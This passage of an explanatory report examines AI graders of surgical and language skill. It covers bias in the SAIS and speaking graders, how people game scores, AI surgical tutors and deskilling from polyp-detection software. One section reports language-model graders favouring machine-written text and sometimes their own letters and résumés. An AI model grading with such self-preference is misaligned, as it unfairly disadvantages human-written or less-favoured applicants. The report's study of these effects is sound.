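The disadvantaged group changed with the skill and the hospital. At USC, SAIS's low grades for needle handling were less reliable for novices, but its low grades for needle driving were less reliable for experts. In Houston, low grades for needle driving were less reliable for novices, and the gap was more than twice as large. Someone who had checked only needle driving at USC would have tried to protect experts in Houston, where novices were the disadvantaged group.

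Surgeons rarely choose patients by prostate size, but Kiyasseh and colleagues found that typical prostate sizes differed between hospitals. Surgeons at one hospital could therefore be wrongly given low grades more often than surgeons at another, simply because of who lives nearby.

Some of the caseload gaps may come from how often each group does poor work. In the study's data, the human raters gave low grades to 65% of novices' clips and 45% of experts'. Suppose an AI grader is right about 80% of low-skill clips and 80% of high-skill clips in both groups. Out of 100 novice clips, it gives 52 correct low grades and 7 wrong ones, so 88% of its low grades are correct. Out of 100 expert clips, it gives 36 correct low grades and 11 wrong ones, so 77% are correct. This gap is much like the one for needle driving at USC, even though the grader makes mistakes about both groups' work at the same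 rate.

This can't easily explain the gaps against novices, because novices do poor work more often, which should make low verdicts on them more reliable. Kiyasseh and colleagues also retrained SAIS on equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill clips from novices and experts, and the bias persisted, which suggests that unbalanced training data didn't cause it. But they didn't balance the test clips, so the groups could still have differed in how often they did poor work there.

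The Houston figures are also uncertain because they come from 20 videos by only five surgeons. At most four of those surgeons can have been novices, so the 0.57 may mostly reflect the habits of one or two people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.75, researchers would need about 1,100 low verdicts in each group, and more if many of the clips came from the same surgeons. The Houston data included only 220 needle-driving clips in total.

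The figures would also change in ordinary use. The developers tested SAIS on equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill clips. With that mix, if a grader classifies 80% of each kind correctly, 80% of its low-skill verdicts are correct. If only a fifth of a hospital's clips showed low skill, half of the same grader's low-skill verdicts would be wrong.

All of these results assume that the human labels are correct. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023), the raters were medical students and surgical residents who followed strict rules. They rated needle handling as low skill if the surgeon gripped the needle three or more times, and needle driving as low skill if the surgeon adjusted the needle at least four times on the way through the tissue or pulled it back out. Simple rules help raters agree,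 but an expert may have a good reason for a third grip. SAIS could then be counted as wrong on a clip that a senior surgeon would have graded the same way.

### Teaching the grader where to look

Kiyasseh and colleagues developed TWIX (training with explanations) to stop SAIS from relying on irrelevant moments in a clip. Two raters marked the parts of each low-skill clip that justified the low grade, such as the extra grips, and the researchers kept the parts that both had marked. An additional network learned to predict the marked frames while SAIS learned to grade, and training penalised mistakes in both tasks.

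The researchers judged TWIX by whether it made verdicts more reliable for the worst-off group, which is sensible because a grader can also close a gap by getting worse for everyone else. For needle handling at USC, the reliability of low verdicts on novices rose by only 2%. For needle driving there, the gains were 19% for the worst-off group by prostate size and 20% by cancer severity. The paper gives the gain by caseload as 32% in one place and 20% in another. The lower figure seems more likely, since a 32% rise from 0.75 would make nearly every low verdict correct.

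At USC, TWIX also made SAIS slightly more accurate overall at needle driving, raising its AUC from 0.821 to 0.843. But all the marked clips came from USC, and the benefits didn't carry over well to other hospitals. When results were grouped by prostate size, the gain in needle driving was 1% at St. Antonius, compared with 19% at USC. In Houston, the worst-off group gained only occasionally, and where its results got worse, SAIS had usually become less accurate overall. The researchers think this is because surgeons at different hospitals stitch differently.

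They also tried two other remedies. One added medium-skill clips to the low-skill category, which roughly doubled the training set from 742 clips to 1,522. The other began by training the image-processing part of SAIS on about 8 million unlabelled frames from all three hospitals. The table shows how much each remedy changed the reliability of needle-handling verdicts on the worst-off groups at USC.

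| Remedy | "Low skill" verdicts | "High skill" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| More training clips | +3.7% | −6.7% |
| Unlabelled surgical images | +7.7% | −7.0% |
| TWIX | +3.0% | +4.0% |

The first two remedies reduced underskilling more than TWIX did, but they made overskilling worse. The paper doesn't explain why. The remedies may have made SAIS more likely to rate a clip as high skill, which would have much the same effect as lowering the cut score. The remaining low ratings would be more reliable, but more poor work would pass. That would be surprising for the extra clips, because putting medium work in the low category should have made SAIS rate more clips as low skill.

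A hospital that measured only wrong low grades would have chosen the unlabelled images, and its patients would have borne the consequences. TWIX avoided this trade-off, but its gains in needle handling were small, and it requires someone to mark the important moments in the training clips. Kiyasseh and colleagues don't claim to know how much bias is acceptable, and they had too few surgeons to test for bias by race, sex or ethnicity.

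### A native speaker fails an English test

Automated language tests already affect people's careers. In 2017 Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet with two degrees, had been treating horses in Australia for two years and wanted to stay permanently. She took the Pearson Test of English Academic, which uses software to score speech. The Irish Times' *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa* reported that she did well in reading and writing but scored 74 for speaking, below the 79 the government required.

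Those five points mattered because of how Australia selected skilled migrants. According to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*, Kennedy needed 60 immigration points and had 45 without the test. "Superior" English would have added 20, but her result added only 10, leaving her at 55. The immigration department said, correctly, that Irish nationals didn't have to take an English test for this visa, but the exemption came with no points, so it would not have helped her. She applied for a visa through her Australian husband instead, which cost $7,000 rather than $3,670. Australia was short of horse vets at the time, so if the score was wrong, it could have harmed people well beyond her family.

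Pearson denied that anything was wrong with its test or software. Its head of English for the region, Sasha Hampson, said that Australia set a high bar for permanent visas. Gizmodo reported that Hampson also argued that the test only produces a score and does not pass or fail anyone. The company offered Kennedy a free resit in five weeks, but she worried that her visa would run out before the immigration department processed a new application.

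Pearson's reply is partly fair, since the government chose the cut score and a 74 doesn't mean that someone can't speak English. But an educated native speaker ought to be able to reach even a high cut score. Perhaps Kennedy misunderstood a task or spoke stiffly to the computer, so that her score partly measured how well she handled the test. It's unclear from the news reports whether her accent played any part, and one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

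Pearson has since brought more people into the marking, but not for the aspect of speaking that Kennedy complained about. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, human experts now also mark the content of answers in 7 of the 22 question types, partly to catch copied answers, and a second expert decides when the first disagrees with the machine. Software alone still marks pronunciation and fluency, which Pearson says protects candidates because no person judges their accents. This does protect them from a marker's prejudice, but the recording the software marks still includes their accents, and the software may have learned to score some accents lower.

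### Accents and automated scores

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined whether two speaking graders used a person's first language when scoring their English. Neither was Pearson's. One works from a transcript alone and the other from both the transcript and the sound. The researchers looked for a direction in each model's internal numbers that separated, say, Dutch speakers from everyone else. They then calculated how far this direction lined up with the one that raises the score fastest. If θ is the angle between them, the measure is:

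B = 1 − cos θ

A value of 1 means the attribute does not affect the score. If the value is below 1, having more of the attribute tends to raise the score, and if it is above 1, having more tends to lower it. The table gives the average value at an earlier and a later stage of each model. For comparison, it also gives the effect of reaching B2, an upper-intermediate level of English.

| Attribute | Transcript grader, earlier | Transcript grader, later | Speech grader, earlier | Speech grader, later |
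|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch first language | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Gujarati first language | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| English at B2 or above | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The speech grader's internal numbers contained information about speakers' first language. At the earlier stage, a simple classifier could use them to pick out Dutch or Gujarati speakers with about 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the grader's score was barely sensitive to that information. This is encouraging, because a model's internal numbers can reflect an accent without the accent raising or lowering the score. Labroo and colleagues conclude that the speech grader stayed close to neutral. That seems a little generous for Dutch at the later stage, where the score was as sensitive to whether a speaker was Dutch as to whether they spoke English at B2 or above.

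Although the transcript grader had no audio, it was much more sensitive to first language, presumably through speakers' choice of words and grammar. This might not be unfair, because human examiners gave the Dutch speakers in the training data 0.82 points more than the others, on a scale from 0 to 6, and gave the Gujarati speakers 0.45 points less. The grader may have learned that wording common among Dutch speakers is often good English. But it could also mark down an excellent Gujarati speaker for using wording common among weaker ones. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare its scores for equally good speakers with different first languages.

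Such comparisons need many more speakers than researchers usually have. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) tested a grader on English speakers from ten Asian language groups. The grader's correlation with human scores ranged from 0.40 in one group to 0.94 in another, but the groups had only 4 to 20 speakers each. With ten speakers per group, a grader whose true correlation was 0.8 for every group could easily produce results from about 0.34 to 0.95 by chance. The paper rightly says its groups are too small to guarantee fairness to any of them.

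Errors in a group's favour can matter too. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study of written English in which a model scored all four language groups tested more leniently than human raters did, and German speakers most leniently. The developers had trained the model on essays from the same groups answering the same questions, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it did, and German speakers competed with the other groups for a limited number of places, the other groups would lose out even though the model had scored them leniently too.

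### Bias among human raters

Human raters may be no fairer than software, and some evidence from medical training suggests they are biased. *Sex, Race, and Ethnicity Differences Among Residents* (Kim, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) examined American training programmes' ratings of 19,492 second-year residents in six specialties. About 22% of White residents were rated in roughly the top fifth of their programme, compared with 15% of Asian residents and 15% of residents from groups under-represented in medicine, such as Black and Hispanic doctors. In surgery, after adjustment for sex and a medical knowledge exam, the odds of a top rating were 39% lower for Asian residents and 42% lower for under-represented groups than for White residents. Women had slightly better odds than men across the six specialties.

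These gaps may come from prejudice, but the study can't prove it, because a knowledge exam doesn't measure how well someone operates or treats patients. Unequal training could also be responsible. *Differential attainment in assessment of postgraduate surgical trainees* (Jones, Prusmetikul and Whitehorn, 2024), a review of 53 papers, describes a study in which White trainees did more major operations than trainees from ethnic minorities. If less operating experience leaves some trainees less skilled, even a perfect grader would score them lower, and replacing the human raters wouldn't close that gap.

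Experiments can separate prejudice from real differences in skill by showing raters the same work with and without the person's identity. In *Assessment of Implicit Gender Bias During Evaluation of Procedural Competency*, 51 teachers of emergency medicine each rated 60 videos of procedures. Women's average score was 0.12 points higher when raters could tell the person's gender than when they couldn't, and men's was 0.06 points higher. The difference between these two changes could easily have arisen by chance, so the experiment found no sign of gender bias.

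The evidence from surgery is mixed. Jones and colleagues describe one study of keyhole surgery in which raters who didn't know the trainees' identities gave men and women similar scores. However, blinded and unblinded scores agreed less often for women than for men. In another study, male trainers rated women lower than men, while female trainers rated both about the same. A third found that women performed better than men in keyhole surgery, particularly when women rated them.

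The case against human raters is strongest when they know the trainee and give an overall impression, and weaker when they score a video of one procedure. A board can also hide a surgeon's identity from human raters, as Japan already does. An AI grader should therefore be compared with a panel of blinded experts, because a programme director who has worked with the trainee for years would be much easier to beat.

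An AI grader is easier to check for bias than a panel of human referees, because researchers can run it on thousands of recordings and measure its errors for each group. But referees have different biases, so a surgeon graded unfairly by one may be graded more fairly by the next. If a whole country used the same AI grader, a surgeon it misjudged would face the same bias at every hospital.

An AI system can treat people unequally even when their identities are hidden from it. Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SAIS, which grades surgical skill from video, on medical students stitching a gel model with a surgical robot. SAIS wasn't given the students' gender, but its low grades were less reliable for men than for women. TWIX, a method that trains the system using human experts' explanations, reduced the problem.

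## What people do when a score judges them

Researchers usually test an AI grader on recordings of people who had no reason to care about its score. When a licence or a job starts to depend on that score, people adjust their behaviour to it, and the grader may become less accurate even if its software stays the same.

A surgeon who needs a higher score from an AI grader can practise until their operations go better. They can concentrate on the skills the grader scores and neglect the others. They can choose which operations are graded, for instance by submitting a video of an easy gallbladder removal and withholding one of a difficult removal. Or they can cheat, perhaps by submitting a colleague's operation as their own.

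Narrowing, selecting and deceiving are kinds of gaming, which is raising a score without raising the competence it stands for. Narrowing is the least clear-cut kind, because practising a scored skill usually does some good, and a trainee may narrow their practice in good faith after reading the marking scheme.

### Ten hours of practice

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law doesn't indicate how much damage to expect.

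Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out one way the damage happens in a 1991 model of an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employee's pay, w, is a fixed amount plus a reward for measured performance:

w = α + βx

Here α is the fixed amount, x is measured performance and β is how strongly pay depends on x. Effort spent on one task leaves less for the others, so a larger β draws effort away from tasks that x doesn't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do better with a small β, or even a flat wage, than by rewarding only what is easy to measure. When an AI does the grading, a small β means attaching low stakes to its scores.

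The same thing can happen to a trainee surgeon with ten hours to practise. An hour on tissue handling adds 2 points to the trainee's competence and 1 to the AI score. An hour on smooth motion adds 0.5 to competence and 3 to the score.

| How the trainee spends ten hours | Gain in competence | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| All on tissue handling | 20 | 10 |
| Half on each | 12.5 | 20 |
| All on smooth motion | 5 | 30 |

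A trainee who wants the highest score practises only smooth motion and gains 5 in competence instead of 20. The trainee improves, so the rising score is partly accurate, but it ranks the three plans in the reverse order of how much competence they build.

The grader could still have passed an honest validation study. If trainees had no reason to try to raise their scores, they might all have split their time evenly and differed only in how long they practised. Someone who practised for 20 hours would then gain twice as much competence as someone who practised for 10, and their score would rise twice as much. The developers would find a perfect correlation between competence and score, but it would hold only until trainees learned which hours of practice raised their scores most.

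Real practice is less extreme, because the tenth hour on one skill usually helps less than the first. If gains grew with the square root of the hours, a trainee maximising their score would spend one hour on tissue handling and nine on smooth motion. They would gain 3.5 in competence, compared with 6.5 under the best plan, so they would still lose about half of the possible gain, rather than three-quarters.

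### An AI tutor for brain surgery

Researchers at McGill University in Montreal studied what happens when people train to an AI system's measures (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*). They compared 23 medical students who had an AI tutor with 23 who got no feedback, and used the performance of 14 staff neurosurgeons as the expert standard. Everyone removed a virtual brain tumour in a simulator five times, with a suction instrument in one hand and forceps in the other.

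The tutor taught only four things, which an algorithm had picked from 270 measures because they had the strongest links with expertise. The two safety measures were the rate of bleeding and the greatest force the student applied with the weaker hand. The two movement measures were how sharply that hand accelerated and how far apart the student held the tips of the instruments. After each attempt the tutor gave spoken and video feedback, and students had to reach expert level on safety before starting on movement.

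The tutored students reached expert level on all four measures. But 52 other measures also changed in their group and not in the untutored one. The researchers tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so about nine would have appeared to change by chance. Nine is too few to explain the 52 changes, although many of the measures overlap, so these were not 52 separate effects.

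The table shows some of the differences between the groups after the last attempt, each as a share of the experts' average.

| Measure | How much lower the tutored students were | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to healthy brain tissue | 76% | Reached expert level |
| Greatest distance between instruments | 97% | Reached expert level |
| Speed of the stronger hand | 48% | Moved further below |
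| Acceleration of the stronger hand | 35% | Moved further below |
| Rate of tumour removal | 32% | Moved further below |

The students became safer and slower. This was a side effect of their training, not deliberate gaming, since they had no licence at stake and nobody had told them about the other measures. The tutor had told them to use less force and accelerate less, but only after each attempt and without pointing to the moments that mattered. Fazlollahi and colleagues think students may have applied this advice to the whole operation. Even the stronger hand slowed down, though the tutor had never mentioned its speed.

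Slower work wasn't clearly worse. Students without a tutor removed the tumour faster as they practised, but they also did more damage to healthy tissue. Many teachers would prefer a careful beginner who can speed up later, though the study didn't follow students long enough to show whether the careful ones did.

Human experts also preferred the tutored students. The students' data came from an earlier randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022). Experts who didn't know which group a student belonged to rated the tutored students higher than the untutored ones, both overall and for economy of movement, even though the tutored students moved their hands more slowly. A grader that relied on hand speed could therefore have marked down the students whom experts thought better.

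### Who supplies the feedback and who keeps the score

McGill's newer tutor scores a student five times a second on a composite scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert) and gives spoken feedback during the operation. In a 2024 trial with 97 trainees, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, those taught by the AI tutor scored 0.33 higher on this scale than those taught by a person. Yet experts who didn't know who had taught whom rated the two groups similarly, giving the AI-taught group 4.30 out of 7 and the human-taught group 4.11.

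The human teachers in that trial couldn't see the system's data on students' errors, so they had to rely on their own observation. Only the AI-taught group had practised with feedback from the system that calculated the score. That group's higher scores are roughly what the multitask model predicts, but the experts judged its students no worse than the others, so the higher scores had no visible drawback.

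The next trial, reported by Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (2025), gave teachers the data. The researchers randomly assigned medical students to three kinds of teaching and analysed results for 87 of them. One group heard the AI tutor's voice. In the second, a human teacher read out the tutor's exact words whenever the system detected an error. In the third, the teacher saw the same alerts but explained the problem in their own words.

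By the fifth practice operation, students whose teacher spoke freely scored 0.26 higher than students with the AI tutor. In a sixth, without feedback, the groups' composite scores didn't differ significantly, which the researchers put down to tiredness. The students then did a longer and more realistic operation, again without feedback. Every group's average was still closer to novice than to expert, at −0.14 for students whose teacher spoke freely, −0.32 for those whose teacher read the script and −0.35 for those with the AI tutor.

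The trial is good evidence that teachers can use AI data well, but the system that supplied the feedback also calculated the outcome score. The results therefore show which kind of teaching raised that score most. There were no blinded expert ratings to show whether the students had also improved in ways the system doesn't measure. A single resident also taught everyone in the most successful group, so some of the advantage may have come from that resident's skill as a teacher.

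Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman argue in *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary on the trial, that how students receive feedback matters as much as its accuracy. They also say that students whose teacher read the script did better than the AI-taught students on the realistic operation, but the two groups' averages, −0.32 and −0.35, are too close to support that.

The wider evidence doesn't suggest that AI tutors mainly teach people to satisfy the tutor. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised expert ratings by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale and made no significant difference to the AI system's own score. If students were mainly learning to satisfy the system, its score would be more likely to rise than the expert ratings. But the ratings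 result depended heavily on one study with a high risk of bias, and the pooled studies included both AI systems that replaced a teacher and systems that helped one.

### Points, certificates and polyps

Blackhall, Cleland and colleagues (2018), in *Barriers and facilitators to deliberate practice using take-home laparoscopic simulators*, held focus groups with 43 surgical trainees and 20 trainers in Britain and Ireland. Four training programmes had given trainees a simulator to use at home, but many trainees had hardly used it. They explained that they gave priority to courses, exams, publications and other activities that earned points at job interviews or counted towards their yearly assessment. One said that "having good dexterity becomes less of a priority".

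Making the simulator compulsory got more people to finish the exercises, but not to keep practising. One trainee said they got the certificate and never went back. Trainers weren't impressed by the certificate, and one thought it proved only that someone had spent time on the machine. A member of the teaching staff also said that trainees had blamed technical faults for not practising, but the records showed none.

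These accounts come from people who volunteered to talk, so they don't show how common any of this is. The trainees neglected their operating skill because the system gave points for papers and exams and none for operating. An AI score for that skill, even an imperfect one, might get them to put some effort back into it. But trainees might also treat the AI score as they had treated the certificate, and stop trying to improve once they reached the pass mark.

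Judging doctors by a number has a longer history in colonoscopy. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of a doctor's patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. This measure is simpler than an AI score, but its history shows how professionals respond to a target over many years.

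A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so finding a second in the same patient doesn't raise it. Suppose two doctors each examine 100 patients, of whom 30 have two adenomas and the rest have none. One doctor finds all 60 adenomas. The other stops looking carefully after finding the first in each patient and misses 30, but both have a detection rate of 30%.

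Doctors use the phrase "one and done" for finding one polyp during a colonoscopy and then looking less carefully for others. This seems to be rare. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023) identifies only one clear instance in a very large literature. The doctors in that instance didn't know that anyone was measuring their detection rate. Money was the more likely cause, because American doctors are generally paid only for the first polyp they remove.

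Counting every adenoma would remove this temptation but add others. Rex points out that it could encourage doctors to send each polyp to the laboratory in a separate bottle, which costs more. Counting polyps of every kind would be simpler still but could reward doctors for removing harmless ones.

Rex also describes a form of selection called indication gaming. In the United States the detection rate has traditionally covered only screening examinations, and some patients who come with symptoms are also due for screening. The doctor can wait until after the examination to decide which reason to record. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 22 of 100 screening patients, which is below the 25% minimum that American specialist societies set in 2015. The doctor also examines 20 patients who could go in either category and finds adenomas in five. Recording only those five as screening patients raises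 the rate to 27 out of 105, or 25.7%, without the doctor finding any more adenomas. Calculating the rate from all examinations would prevent this.

Surgeons who choose which video to submit have a similar opportunity. In Japan's video examination, a surgeon needs 60 points out of 75 to pass. If a surgeon's operations average 55 points, with a standard deviation of 5, about one in six would pass. But the chance that at least one of ten would pass is about 82%, and the best of the ten would score about 63 on average. At present surgeons have to guess which video the referees will like best. If they could run all ten through the same AI grader that the examiners used, they could submit the one with the highest score.

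### Performing for a machine

People may change their behaviour just because they believe an AI system will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly involving job or college applications. Participants presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI system rather than a person to assess them. They seemed to do this because they assumed that AI systems value analysis.

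In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was going to assess them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI one. People adjusted their answers upward for both, but more than twice as much for the AI.

Small shifts like this can change who gets a job. If an employer had required a rating above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them might have crossed that threshold anyway, because people don't give exactly the same answers twice, but Goergen and colleagues found similar patterns with other thresholds.

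The researchers also tried to remove the effect. When they asked people to write down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, people presented themselves much as they did to a human. Telling people that an AI system would do the first round and a human would make the final decision only reduced the effect. A hospital that keeps a human in charge of the final decision therefore shouldn't assume that its staff will behave as they would without the AI system.

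Most of these people were describing themselves, and a self-description is easier to change than a way of operating. Nobody seems to have tested whether surgeons operate differently when they know an AI system will grade the video, but they plausibly would. A surgeon who believes the system rewards smooth, continuous movement might skip a pause they would have used to check the anatomy before cutting, even if pauses don't affect the score.

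Explaining how the grader works would correct false beliefs of this kind, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require some explanation for high-risk uses. The explanation would also show people more exactly which skills they could neglect without lowering their scores. Surgeons have a fair claim to know what they are graded on, so there is a reason to publish the criteria and then make sure they are worth training for.

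People can also do better work when they know they are being watched. Rex describes a study that filmed doctors doing colonoscopies, first without their knowledge and then with it. The results suggested that doctors generally know how to examine the bowel well but may not do it when nobody is checking. If so, an occasional recorded test measures a doctor's ability, but routine recording might also improve their everyday practice, which could help patients more than any score.

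### Graders that like machine-written text

People judged on written work can also have a machine write it. This can help them even if the grader isn't told who wrote the text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it much more often than people did.

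| Item described | Language models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the models are now old. The gap for products is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in taste, but the other two gaps are less certain.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the same experiments and found no detectable sign that each model was recognising its own writing. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6) than expected from the text's general appeal and each model's preference for machine-written text. A candidate would have gained by using a model whose writing all the models favoured, whichever model did the grading.

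Studies of hiring are less reassuring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés to test whether models favour versions they wrote themselves. The models chose their own versions over the human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time, according to *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026). That comparison doesn't show whether the models favour their own text in particular or machine-written text in general.

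Pagan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only machine-written applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of those models graded the letters. The graders broadly agreed on which models wrote better letters. Small free models that run on a laptop did worst, so applicants who couldn't pay for a better model would be at a disadvantage. Some graders also scored their own letters slightly higher, though Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no sign of this.

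When the grader also had the candidate's CV, the effect on scores was modest. The advantage of letters written by the most favoured model fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 on a ten-point scale. With the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates still lost their places to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters. That is a serious loss for those candidates, though it may matter little to an employer with plenty of good applicants.

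Reviewers can also appear to favour machine-written work when they don't. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine learning conferences. At one conference, reviewers who used a language model gave higher scores than other reviewers did, by 0.63 points for machine-assisted papers and only 0.25 points for the rest. The extra leniency towards machine-assisted papers disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality, because reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and machine-assisted papers were more often weak.

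*LLM-REVal* (2025) suggests the opposite. AI reviewers gave machine-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the machine-written paper and collected two human judgements on each. People preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%), a difference that could easily arise by chance. The AI reviewers were also more likely to be wrong about these pairs, because the pairs were chosen for having the largest score gaps.

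For an examiner, the bigger problem may be that machine-written work meets the marking criteria. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that machine-written essays can earn grades as high as students' essays or higher. The marking scheme rewards features of a finished text, so a good mark is weak evidence about the person who handed it in. The paper suggests adding an oral examination in which candidates have to explain and defend what they wrote.

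People can also deliberately deceive graders that read text into giving marks the work doesn't deserve.

Exam halls avoid most of these problems because supervisors can stop candidates from using a language model. Professions also judge people on work done elsewhere, such as case reports, portfolios and job applications, which is much more vulnerable. A model can write a surgeon's case report but can't perform the operation, so grading video of the operation avoids this difficulty.

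### When training to the measure is learning

If a measure is good enough, training to it is learning, and it would be odd to call that gaming. For example, learner drivers may practise parking because the examiner will ask them to park, but they also need to be able to park.

A doctor who wants a higher adenoma detection rate mostly has to look more carefully, which benefits patients. Rex reports that patients were better protected against later cancer after doctors with low rates improved. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a January 2026 review, still describes the rate as the best-validated measure of colonoscopy and cites a study in which each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between screenings. Software that points out polyps can also raise the rate, though there is a separate worry about doctors' own skill when the software is switched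 off.

A score can be imperfect and still lead people to the most useful practice. In the example of the trainee with ten hours, the score went wrong because the less useful hour raised it more. If an hour on tissue handling had added 3 to the score and an hour on smooth motion had added 1, a trainee who cared only about the score would have spent all ten hours on tissue handling and gained the full 20 in competence. Neither number matches the true value of the practice, but the more useful hour raises the score more.

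With diminishing returns, or with more than two skills, the score has to reflect the value of each skill more closely. It also has to include everything important, unless something else covers what it omits. A suturing score could be a good target for trainees who also have to pass an oral examination on when to operate. If it were the only test, trainees would have a reason to neglect learning when to operate.

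A better formula for scoring tissue handling doesn't help if surgeons can choose their best video or submit someone else's. Selecting operations at random and reliably recording who performed them would fix that. It is harder to prevent surgeons from narrowing their efforts to what the score measures, because this looks like conscientious practice.

One way to detect narrowing is to keep a second measure that nobody trains for. A hospital could have blinded experts rate a random sample of operations each year, then compare their ratings and patients' outcomes with the AI scores. If the scores rose while the ratings and outcomes stayed flat, surgeons would probably be learning how to score well more than how to operate well. The McGill trials show why a second measure is useful, since a gap of 0.33 on the AI system's score came with almost no difference in expert ratings.

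Researchers have to keep checking a score against patient outcomes after the score begins to matter. A large group of hospitals in California did this for the adenoma detection rate. It found that the rate was linked to later cancers in one period and again in a later period, when doctors were detecting more adenomas and had known about the target for years. No AI grader of surgery has a comparable record, because no surgical board has yet given surgeons a career reason to train for an AI grader's score.

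## Loss of skill among trainees, practitioners and examiners

Software that marks possible polyps on the screen can help a doctor find more of them during a colonoscopy, but the doctor may come to rely on it and find fewer than before when it is off. That would be deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which the ability never forms, and mis-skilling, in which people adopt an AI system's errors as their own. For example, a surgeon might lose the ability to notice poor stitches (deskilling), while a trainee might never learn to notice them (never-skilling) or might learn from a faulty grader that a good stitch is a poor one (mis-skilling).

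Most of the evidence on skill loss concerns AI that helps professionals do their work. A polyp detector, for example, does some of the searching during a colonoscopy, so the doctor may get less practice at it. An AI grader takes over the judging of an operation but leaves the operation itself to the surgeon, so any loss should appear first in people's ability to judge work, including their own. The colonoscopy studies are therefore only indirect evidence about graders, though they can show whether skilled doctors lose an ability once a machine shares the task.

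### Finding polyps with the software off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

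The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The rates at each centre can also be calculated from the paper's counts.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off |
|---|---|---|
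| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The rates fell most at the two centres that started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because a centre that did unusually well by luck in one period will tend to do worse in the next. But regression to the mean alone should have raised the rates at the centres that started low, and those fell slightly too.

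The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age or sex. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

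Even with the software on, the detection rate in the second period was only 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of polyp detectors may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already lost skill through using AI. But the rate fell both with and without the software, which would also happen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, although these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

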